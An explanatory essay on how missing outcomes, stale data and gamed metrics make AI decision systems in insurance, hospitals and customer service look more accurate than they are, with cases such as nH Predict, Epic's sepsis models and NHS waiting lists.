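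Sellers' choices can create a further bias. Suppose a company offers to buy 3,000 homes. A third of its offers are $20,000 too low, a third are right and a third are $20,000 too high, so its forecasts are right on average. Owners have some idea of what their homes are worth, and they accept 50 of the low offers, 100 of the right ones and 200 of the high ones. The company buys 350 homes and overpays by an average of about $8,600. If the market then falls and its forecasts lag behind, more of its offers will be too high and owners will accept more of them, so the company will buy homes faster as its overpayments grow.

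This is nearly the reverse of the bail example, where the tool looked accurate on the cases with known outcomes but would have done worse on the rest. A home-buying company might test its forecasts against public sale records for the whole market, find no bias and still lose money on the homes it buys. It needs to measure its errors on accepted offers separately, comparing offers of the same age.

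The figures Zillow published do not show how much of its loss came from this kind of selection. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". The company added, in a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that the business needed a large scale to be consistently profitable, which would take too much capital. Sellers' choices probably made the overpayment worse, but a sudden change in the market could have caused large losses on its own.

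### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Missing outcomes are also central to a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. It concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private companies provide government-funded health insurance, mainly to older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, software that estimates how much further care a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing them with past patients.

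Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny or cut short care, and that it knew the model had a 90% error rate. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

Neither number measures the model's errors. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, so he has no obvious reason to play the number down. The plaintiffs present the 90% "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. Their source for the 0.2% is a study of a different market, the individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

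Even if both numbers were right, the error rate could be almost anything. Reversed denials would make up 0.18% of all denials. Assuming the remaining appeals were rightly rejected, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchallenged denials were correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

Official figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are better evidence. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers requests for insurers to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, far more than 0.2%, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

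According to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care, the US health department's inspector general examined 19 insurers' decisions on nursing facility admission requests in June 2024 (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials appealed.

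The American Hospital Association gives the report's figures for naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests. NaviHealth denied 14% of those it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients or providers appealed. These findings support the plaintiffs' claim that appeals usually succeed. But they concern admission to nursing facilities, while many of the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth ended their coverage after they had been admitted. They also don't show what part nH Predict played in any denial.

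A successful appeal does not prove that the original decision was wrong on the evidence then available, since a doctor may have added new records. An insurer might also give in because fighting would cost more than paying. A failed appeal does not prove that a denial was safe, either. The plaintiffs say that Carol Clemens lost her appeal, went home from a nursing facility and had a brain haemorrhage six days later. Darlene Buckner won her appeal within a day, but the plaintiffs say that her admission was delayed because she needed another referral, and that her condition deteriorated. A count of overturned denials would treat Buckner's denial as a corrected mistake and Clemens's as a correct decision.

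The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth employees had targets to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the model predicted. If so, even the length of those stays would be poor evidence of the model's accuracy. When coverage ends on the predicted day, patients who cannot afford to pay will tend to leave soon afterwards. Their stays will match the prediction, and nobody will learn how much care they would have needed.

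UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations about the error rate, the appeal rate and the staff targets. No court has decided whether they are true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law overrode them, and let two contract claims proceed. His ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), treated the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as is normal at such an early stage.

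In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over material on how nH Predict works and how the company uses it, though not its source code. UnitedHealth argued that the tool does not make coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital discharge had more than doubled since the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase could mean more wrong denials or fewer unnecessary stays, and finding out which would require checking what happened to the patients.

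The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients in a class action. Under the timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Few complaints

The inspector general's figures show how easily an organisation could mistake a lack of appeals for accuracy. Out of 10,000 requests, the insurers would deny 1,200 and later overturn about 205 of those denials on appeal. An insurer that counted only overturned denials as errors would report 98% accuracy, but it would be counting all 984 denials that nobody appealed as correct.

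If overturned denials were wrong and the few upheld ones were right, between 17% and 99% of all the denials were wrong. The 95% overturn rate is a poor guide to the true share, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. However, patients may also not appeal because they are too ill or do not know that they can. The inspector general, quoted in the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, wrote that the overturn rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". The association represents doctors, who often have to argue with insurers over such denials, but the concern follows from the figures.

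The same pattern appears in several kinds of insurance. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* summarises data for 2025 in which appeals were again rare. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed plans under Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in Affordable Care Act plans.

A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that a decision was right when people seldom complain about wrong ones. Suppose patients appeal 20% of wrong denials and 1% of right ones. If a particular denial initially seems as likely to be wrong as right, and the patient doesn't appeal, the chance that it was wrong is still about 45%. If patients appealed 95% of wrong denials instead, that chance would fall to about 5%.

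A lack of complaints can be good evidence that a system is causing few failures when those failures are obvious and complaining is easy. A shopper whose bank wrongly blocks a payment finds out at the till and has good reason to call the bank. But a patient whose renewed prescription is slowly damaging their kidneys may feel well and, if they later fall ill, may not connect the illness with the renewal. The absence of reported serious incidents in Utah is therefore stronger evidence against sudden allergic reactions than against slow harm like this.

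An organisation can estimate how many unchallenged decisions were wrong by checking a sample of them. Suppose independent clinicians reviewed a random 200 of the 984 denials that nobody appealed and judged 60 of them wrong. The organisation could then estimate that about 42% of all denials were wrong, with a range of roughly 36% to 47%. Without the review, the range would be 17% to 99%. If the reviewers found a wrongly denied patient in time, that patient might still get the care.

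## Decisions made on late or missing data

A clinician who checks a prescription renewal months later often sees a fuller record than the AI had, including blood tests that had not come back at the time. Developers who test a system on old records have the same advantage. In use, the system may have to work from stale inputs, meaning data that is out of date or missing when it makes the decision.

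Suppose a system is right 97% of the time on fresh data and 70% of the time on stale data, and 5% of its decisions use stale data. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 70%, or 95.65%, which is only 1.35 points below its accuracy on fresh data. Out of 10,000 decisions, 285 of the 9,500 made on fresh data are wrong, as are 150 of the 500 made on stale data. The 5% of decisions that use stale data therefore account for about a third of the errors.

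Decisions made on stale data also tend to cluster, because a broken data feed affects everyone whose records pass through it. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 5% of its decisions over 20 days use stale data, those could all fall on one day of outage. The system would make about 30 errors on each of the other 19 days and 300 on that day, and its average accuracy would still be 95.65%. Reviewers who rely on the same feed would probably notice nothing, so the acceptance rate might not change either.

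Even a chart of accuracy on the day of the outage could look normal. If a late feed hid all the signs of danger from the cautious AI in the renewal example, its recall would fall from 95% to zero, but its accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

### Why test records look better than live ones

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured the difference between live and historical data at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model predicts which patients will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection, during their stay. They developed it on a research database that received records between a day and a week late. For daily predictions, they built a faster feed, delayed by less than eight hours. They ran the model on this feed for a year without showing clinicians the scores, then reran it on the research database's version of the same patients'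 records.

The AUROC was 0.778 on the previous year's historical data, 0.767 on the live data and 0.783 on the later version of the live data. The drop of 0.011 from the historical data to the live data combines a loss of 0.016 from using live data with a gain of 0.005 from the change of year. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

A more serious problem did not show up in the average. During the winter, a fault delayed the feed of admissions and transfers, and the model failed to run on 10 of the year's 356 days. In 46 of 26,864 hospital stays, the live and historical risk scores differed by at least half the scale. Of these 46 stays, 41 included many days on which the model had not run. Nobody was using the scores to treat patients, but a hospital that did could not have detected the problem from the yearly AUROC.

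Records that staff fill in afterwards can make a test of an AI system too easy without any fault in the software. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a nurse who sees a patient at about 8:20 and enters the observation at 10:13, with 8:20 as its time. A test of what the system would have predicted at 9:00 would then include an observation that the nurse had not yet entered. Laboratory results cause the same problem if the test uses the time when a nurse took the sample, because a positive result for bacteria often arrives more than a day later.

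Default values can make missing data look reassuring. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied Massachusetts hospitals where the software treated a blank oxygen field as "room air", meaning that the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. That is a sensible guess when staff record oxygen only for patients who need it. But if the oxygen data feed failed, a patient on a high dose would look the same as one who needed none. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County had a similar fault when it received zeros in place of real entries.

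Some models train on information that doesn't exist until after the decision. American hospitals finalise diagnosis codes, which they use for billing, after a patient leaves. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on these codes alone predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.97. The most useful codes included brain death and palliative care. One model also relied on the code for a scratched cornea, perhaps because doctors have time to record minor injuries only when a patient is stable.

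This mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 models that predicted events during a hospital stay, all built on a well-known public database, and 37 of them (40%) used codes from the same stay despite an explicit warning in the database's documentation. Researchers with private data may have no such warning, but the review can't show how often they make the same mistake.

### The first Epic sepsis model

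Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a recall of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, but only about 12% of them had sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the flagged patients who had sepsis, but 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

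Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic used billing codes, which can show that a patient had sepsis at some point but are a poor guide to whether a warning came before the sepsis began.

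In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked whether a sepsis prediction model warned doctors of anything they didn't already suspect. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs partly reveal the answer. The team took each patient's highest score from 77,582 hospital stays, then repeated this using only scores from before progressively earlier cut-off times. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had recognised or begun treating sepsis.

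| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest test, the model did no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria, so a test that used all predictions made before the patient met the criteria still counted many late warnings as successes.

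Leakage probably explains only part of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, because predicting sepsis earlier is also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, so perhaps the other 0.06 came from its reliance on doctors' decisions. The 0.47 may also slightly understate the model's performance, because a patient whose doctors act within hours of arrival has had few scores, while one who never develops sepsis may have had days of scores, and so more chances of a high one.

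An alert that arrives after a doctor orders a blood test could still speed up treatment. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began. But staff who look harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody gets better care.

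### Version 2

Epic released a rebuilt sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the rebuilt model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Version 2 did better than the original at all four health systems where Wong's team tested it. Dutta's team ran it silently in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports another silent run at three other hospitals in the Boston area. Each team also tried a stricter test.

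| Evaluation | Hospital visits | Usual AUROC | Stricter test | AUROC on stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | Only scores before orders suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | Only scores before the first lactate order | 0.75 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | Scores judged hour by hour | 0.62 |

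The result from Wong's four systems is the best evidence that Epic fixed much of the leakage. Clinicians there could see the alerts, and the alerts may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that version 2 did not get significantly worse when they left out scores made after doctors had recognised sepsis. That seems too generous. They found no drop when they left out scores made after blood cultures or antibiotics, but their main definition of sepsis already excluded scores made after whichever came first. Using the lactate test as the cutoff is more informative, and the AUROC then fell to 0.75.

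Tuttle and colleagues object to the usual method. When they applied it, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, but a nurse on the ward doesn't know when those eight hours begin. When they instead tested at each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six under the usual method. The AUROC dropped to 0.53 when they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, because early false alarms silenced later, useful warnings. These hospitals used a version that Epic had not adapted to local data, which may explain part of the poor result.

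A correct alert can also be too late to help. In Tuttle's study, the median alert came two hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, a widely used definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met those criteria. If that is typical, clinicians would have acted about five hours before the median alert. Clinicians probably suspect sepsis sooner in a survey than on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

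### Testing with the data as it stood

A replay test repeats past decisions using only the data that the system had at the time, so the tester needs to know when the computer stored each item. This can be hours after the time recorded on the item. Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting data by storage time and publishing a short statement of when each kind of input becomes available.

The developers' guide describes a check in which the tester runs a patient's whole record through the software, then feeds it in gradually, stopping at each moment when the system would have made a prediction. If the results differ, later information is leaking into earlier predictions. But most hospital record systems don't keep a full history of changes, so it may be impossible to reconstruct what a record contained on a past date. Saving a copy of the inputs with every decision avoids this problem.

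An organisation can then report accuracy and recall separately by the age of the data. In the opening example, it would publish 97% for fresh data and 70% for stale data beside the average of 95.65%. It can also use the age of the data to trigger an alarm. The errors from an outage may stay hidden for months because outcomes are delayed, but a computer can detect within minutes that no laboratory results have arrived since midnight.

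Testers can learn how an outage would affect a system before a real one happens by delaying the data on purpose. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* did this with models that estimate blood-test results in intensive care. It withheld related results from the current hour and the one before, since these might not be back yet. A renewal service could withhold the last day, week and month of records in turn to find the point at which recall becomes unacceptable. It should also test blank fields and default values, because a broken feed may produce these rather than just delay the correct data.

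A service can use these results to set a rule for when the system must decline to decide. Suppose waiting for fresh data would raise accuracy from 70% to 97%. Delaying 100 stale decisions would then prevent 27 errors, which would be worthwhile if an average error did more harm than about four delays. Most renewals can wait a day. When renewals can't wait, the service needs enough clinicians to handle a whole day's requests at once, and they need another source of information.

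Version 2 of the sepsis model shows how much such a rule can lower recall. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count was not yet available, because those scores were unreliable. They also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The team set the alert threshold to give a recall of 60% among the remaining patients. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower recall to between 42% and 54%. Declining to score them may well be right, but a hospital still needs to know how many patients the model cannot warn it about.

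### Stale data in AI agents

AI agents often work from saved copies of a company's records, which may be out of date. A test that uses a fixed set of documents can't detect this, because the documents never change. *ChurnBench* (2026) simulates business records that change over time and keeps a permanent log of what was true at each moment. In its tests, the risk of a stale answer depended on how often the system refreshed its copies and how quickly the records changed, not on how long ago the store of copies was first built.

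If a record changes at random, once a month on average, and the system refreshes its copy every day, the copy will be out of date roughly 2% of the time. With a weekly refresh, it will be out of date about 11% of the time. If a hospital patient's record changes once a day on average, even a daily refresh leaves the copy out of date about 37% of the time. A single refresh schedule for every kind of record could therefore be safe for addresses but dangerous for blood results.

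An agent given the latest information may not use it. In the harder tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a small pilot, the material retrieved for the agent included the correct, current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Another benchmark, *STALE* (2026), has 400 cases that test whether agents recognise that something they remember about a user is no longer true.

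Information can also become outdated while an agent is deciding what to do. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In one task, they had to click on a moving balloon. At the higher speeds tested, clicks based on the agent's first view of the screen always missed, while clicks based on the latest view before the agent committed to its action always hit. The response time was the same in both cases, so besides responding faster, an agent could avoid these misses by checking the balloon's position again just before clicking.

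## How organisations raise the figures without better decisions

An organisation with a disappointing accuracy figure can raise it by improving its decisions or by changing what it counts. Changing what it counts is usually quicker and cheaper, and often nobody involved considers it cheating.

### Leaving out the hard cases

Suppose an AI is right in 99% of easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and in 70% of hard ones. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70%, or 96.1%. In 10,000 cases it makes 390 errors, 300 of them in hard cases. If the organisation declares the hard cases out of scope and excludes them from the calculation, the reported accuracy rises to 99%. The AI still makes all 390 errors, but the report leaves out 77% of them.

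Sending the hard cases to staff is different, because the AI no longer decides them. This is legitimate, and often the safest way to use a system that can identify the cases it handles badly. Whether decisions improve depends on how well staff decide those cases.

| Who decides the hard tenth | Reported accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with every case counted | 96.1% | 96.1% |
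| AI, with hard cases left out of the count | 99% | 96.1% |
| Staff who are right 90% of the time | 99% | 98.1% |
| Overloaded staff who are right 60% of the time | 99% | 95.1% |

A fair report would give the share of cases sent elsewhere for a decision, how often those decisions were right and how long people waited for them. The organisation also has to set the routing rule before anyone knows which cases the AI got wrong, or staff can reclassify its failures as hard cases afterwards. In Utah, Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests, so an accuracy figure for completed renewals would cover only about a quarter of the requests.

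An average can mislead even when every published number is correct. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) reported that callers waited on hold for an average of 15 minutes before speaking to an employee. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, found that the agency's figures were accurate and that its service had improved. But the average counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. About 24 million of the 33 million callers who reached an employee did so through a callback, after an average wait of 109 minutes. Including that time would raise the average to roughly an hour and a half. The average also leaves out about 25 million calls that ended without service.

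Callbacks should arguably be counted separately, because waiting for a callback is less tiresome than staying on hold. The agency published callback waits for a few months, but in July 2025 it removed them along with most of its other telephone figures. Employees told the auditors that the choice of metrics reflected what the agency's changing leaders thought most important.

The average wait on hold nearly halved that month, when the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones. The auditors did not check whether this made service worse for visitors to those offices. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* says waits at field offices fell by nearly 30%.

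### Easier cases and fewer flags

Taking on more easy cases also raises average accuracy. This happened at the renewal service, even though its updated AI was worse at every kind of request. In the present example, if easy cases grow from 90% to 95% of the total, average accuracy rises to 97.55% with no change in the AI.

Turning hard cases away is worse, because someone may go without help. New York State publishes death rates after heart surgery for each hospital and surgeon. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, cite research that found such reporting gives providers a reason to decline complicated patients. The state adjusts its rates for how ill patients were, which reduces this incentive but evidently doesn't remove it. Bevan and Hamblin also cite evidence that New York had the lowest adjusted death rate of any state within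 a few years, so publication may well have saved lives overall.

The mix of cases affects acceptance rates too. Third Bit's *How to Be Wrong*, a lesson on measuring AI coding tools, describes a hypothetical vendor whose acceptance rate rises from 25% to 40% in three months. Better suggestions could explain the rise, but so could simpler tasks, tighter deadlines or programmers who have become less critical.

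An operator can raise both accuracy and the acceptance rate by changing the decision threshold so that the system flags fewer cases. Suppose the renewal service moves from the cautious AI's threshold to the original AI's. Accuracy rises from 90.05% to 98.41%. If reviewers overrule every needless flag and approve everything else, the acceptance rate rises from 90.1% to 99.0%, because needless flags fall from 990 to 99. A manager watching only these two figures would see an improvement, even though the change lets 55 more dangerous renewals through.

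The threshold for success can also be lowered. The Welsh Ambulance Service had a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. When it kept missing the target, the requirement fell to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005.

### Approval by default

Suppose reviewers open 4,000 of 10,000 recommendations and approve 90% of those. If the software treats the 6,000 unopened recommendations as approved, the acceptance rate is 96%. If the reviewers get busier and open only 1,000, still approving 90%, the rate rises to 99%. Counting unopened recommendations as approved may be reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, but the organisation should also publish how many recommendations reviewers opened and approved.

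Requiring reasons only for refusals can discourage reviewers from refusing, because the reasons, though useful to developers, take time to write. Suppose the extra work halves the refusals of both right and wrong recommendations in the renewal example. The acceptance rate rises from 97.3% to 98.7%, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 13.6% to 6.8%. Asking reviewers for a sentence of explanation on a random sample of approvals would spread the work more evenly and give some evidence that they had read what they approved.

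The American health insurer Cigna built a system that let its doctors deny claims with almost no effort. Many states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on Cigna's PxDx system, which checks each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as justifying it. Company doctors then signed off on denials in batches when the two didn't match. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said that doctors there could submit 50 denials in ten seconds.

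Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it repeatedly declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He said that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

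Muney may be right that most of the denials were justified, since a simple rule can work well for simple claims, but the doctors' signatures are not evidence of this. According to the former employees, the doctors did not see patient records, so they had little basis for rejecting a recommendation. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

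### Reviewers who check their own work

One of those denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer later judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. If Cigna's own doctors had set the reference answers for an accuracy test, this denial would have counted as correct.

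If reviewers set the reference answers themselves and approve everything, the AI's measured accuracy is 100%. If they object only to real errors but miss half of the 390 in the earlier example, they will report an accuracy of 98.05% instead of 96.1%.

Asking a panel to re-examine disagreements can introduce a similar bias. Suppose reviewers disagree with the AI in 400 of 10,000 cases, and a panel re-examines those 400 and sides with the AI in 150. Agreement rises from 96% to 97.5%. The panel may be right about all 150, but nobody has re-examined the 9,600 agreements, so the review can only raise the figure. The panel should also judge a random sample of the agreements, without seeing the AI's answers.

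### Choosing the dates

If a service has a true accuracy of 96.1% and checks 1,000 decisions a month, its monthly figure will vary by about 0.6 points (one standard deviation) through chance alone. The best month of the year will show about 97.1% on average, so a company that chooses its reporting period after seeing the results can raise its figure by about a point without making better decisions. The figure will be higher still if the period ends before slow failures are discovered.

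Changes to who is counted can also cluster in the last weeks before a deadline. The NHS in England aimed in 2025–26 for 65% of patients to wait no more than 18 weeks for planned hospital care. It hit the target, but HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* cites experts who attributed most of the improvement in March, the final month, to a record number of cases that left the waiting list without a recorded completion.

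Such removals can raise the percentage even if no one is treated. If 620 of 1,000 people on a list have waited less than 18 weeks, the figure is 62%. Removing 50 people who have waited longer raises it to 65.3%.

Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, calculated that unreported removals from the list averaged about 245,000 a month between April 2023 and March 2025. For comparison, the whole list shrank by about 30,000 between April and May 2025. Many removals are probably proper, since they include duplicate referrals and treatments that staff failed to record at the time. Patients who miss a first appointment can also be removed this way.

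The government paid hospitals to check their waiting lists. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026) contains an opposition MP's record of ministers' answers. According to these answers, providers received £33 for each waiting-time clock they stopped above an agreed baseline, for a total of £32.5 million in 2025–26. The health department said it had no figure for how many cases were removed through this checking. When an MP asked whether GPs had any incentive to remove patients who did not reply to messages, which would also treat silence as consent, the answer covered only one payment scheme.

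The minister responsible replied, in Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026), that more than 85% of all removals follow patient care and that unreported removals have been below pre-pandemic levels. These figures make a sudden purge of the list less likely, but they don't show how many of the removed patients still needed treatment. Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* sensibly argues that the checking is legitimate but the public should know if it accounts for much of the fall. Publishing the reasons for removal, and the number of patients hospitals later put back on the list, would do much to settle the question.

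### Quotas for using AI

Employers have recently created many opportunities for staff to game AI metrics. Gong, Hou and colleagues (*When Less Is More*, 2026) studied a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to each send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

The quota got people to try the tool. In the month before the rule, 14.8% of employees had used it, and three months later 59.1% had. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% sent no more than 220. Employees rushed to send queries near the end of the month, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

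The company then halved the quota. Its branches adopted the change at different times, or not at all that year, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota cut usage by about 29 queries per employee, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. The fall in useful queries was too small to distinguish from chance. Sales per salesperson rose by about 7%, though this estimate comes from only eight branches and has a wide margin of error.

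Even an informal ranking can have this effect. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by how many tokens, or fragments of text, their AI tools processed. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* describes employees automating unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told staff the ranking would not affect their performance reviews, but that several worried managers were watching it anyway.

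Amazon has since shut the leaderboard down. In new guidelines, it tells engineers that usage is not the goal (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*), but it has not abandoned such metrics (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*).

These targets were for using AI, and a pointless query mostly wastes time and money. A target for accepting AI recommendations could do more damage, because each pointless acceptance puts an unchecked recommendation into effect. LeadDev reports that some engineering managers have set such targets, and quotes a developer advocate who warns that programmers may accept suggestions just to look productive. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

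### Calls avoided

Companies often judge customer-service bots by the share of calls that never reach staff. Suppose a bot answers 10,000 callers, solves the problem for 6,000 and passes 2,000 to staff, while the other 2,000 hang up in frustration. The bot has kept 80% of calls away from staff but solved only 60% of the problems. Hiding the option to speak to a person would raise the first figure and probably lower the second.

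In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The staff union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts and apologised. TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* quotes a statement in which the bank conceded that its initial assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors. The bank may simply have mistaken a temporary dip for a lasting one, but the people answering the phones could have corrected the error before the bank announced the cuts.

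Automation can also keep dissatisfied people out of a survey. At the Social Security Administration, 87% of callers who answered a post-call survey in 2025 said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. But callers who dealt only with the automated service, which handled 37% of all calls, could not take the survey.

### Pressure, deceit and audits

Few of these practices require anyone to lie. An employee who sends 200 queries has done what the company asked, and a hospital clerk who deletes a duplicate referral has improved the data. But presenting a figure while knowing that it will mislead is deceitful, even if the figure is correct. An operator who changes the threshold deceives people by publishing only the higher accuracy, knowing that recall has fallen sharply. If the operator publishes the lower recall, others can challenge the decision.

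*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* argues that when an organisation reports meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell real success from several kinds of failure. British ambulance services nonetheless provide good evidence for keeping targets.

All four UK countries adopted the target of reaching 75% of the most urgent ambulance calls within eight minutes. Only England made it part of a published rating that could embarrass a service and threaten its chief executive's job. Three of England's 32 ambulance services met the target in 2000–01, before the ratings began, and 26 of 31 met it four years later. The other countries missed it by wide margins. English services barely increased the share of less urgent calls they reached within eight minutes, which the ratings did not set a target for.

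The contrast suggests that the ratings changed what services did but had little effect on areas the ratings left out. Some of the gain may not have been real. LSE, the university where Bevan works, notes that inspectors found signs of gaming by English hospitals and ambulance services. In a debate in a medical journal, James Gubb argued that the focus on targets had ignored underlying problems in patient care, while Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, maintained that the improvements were real.

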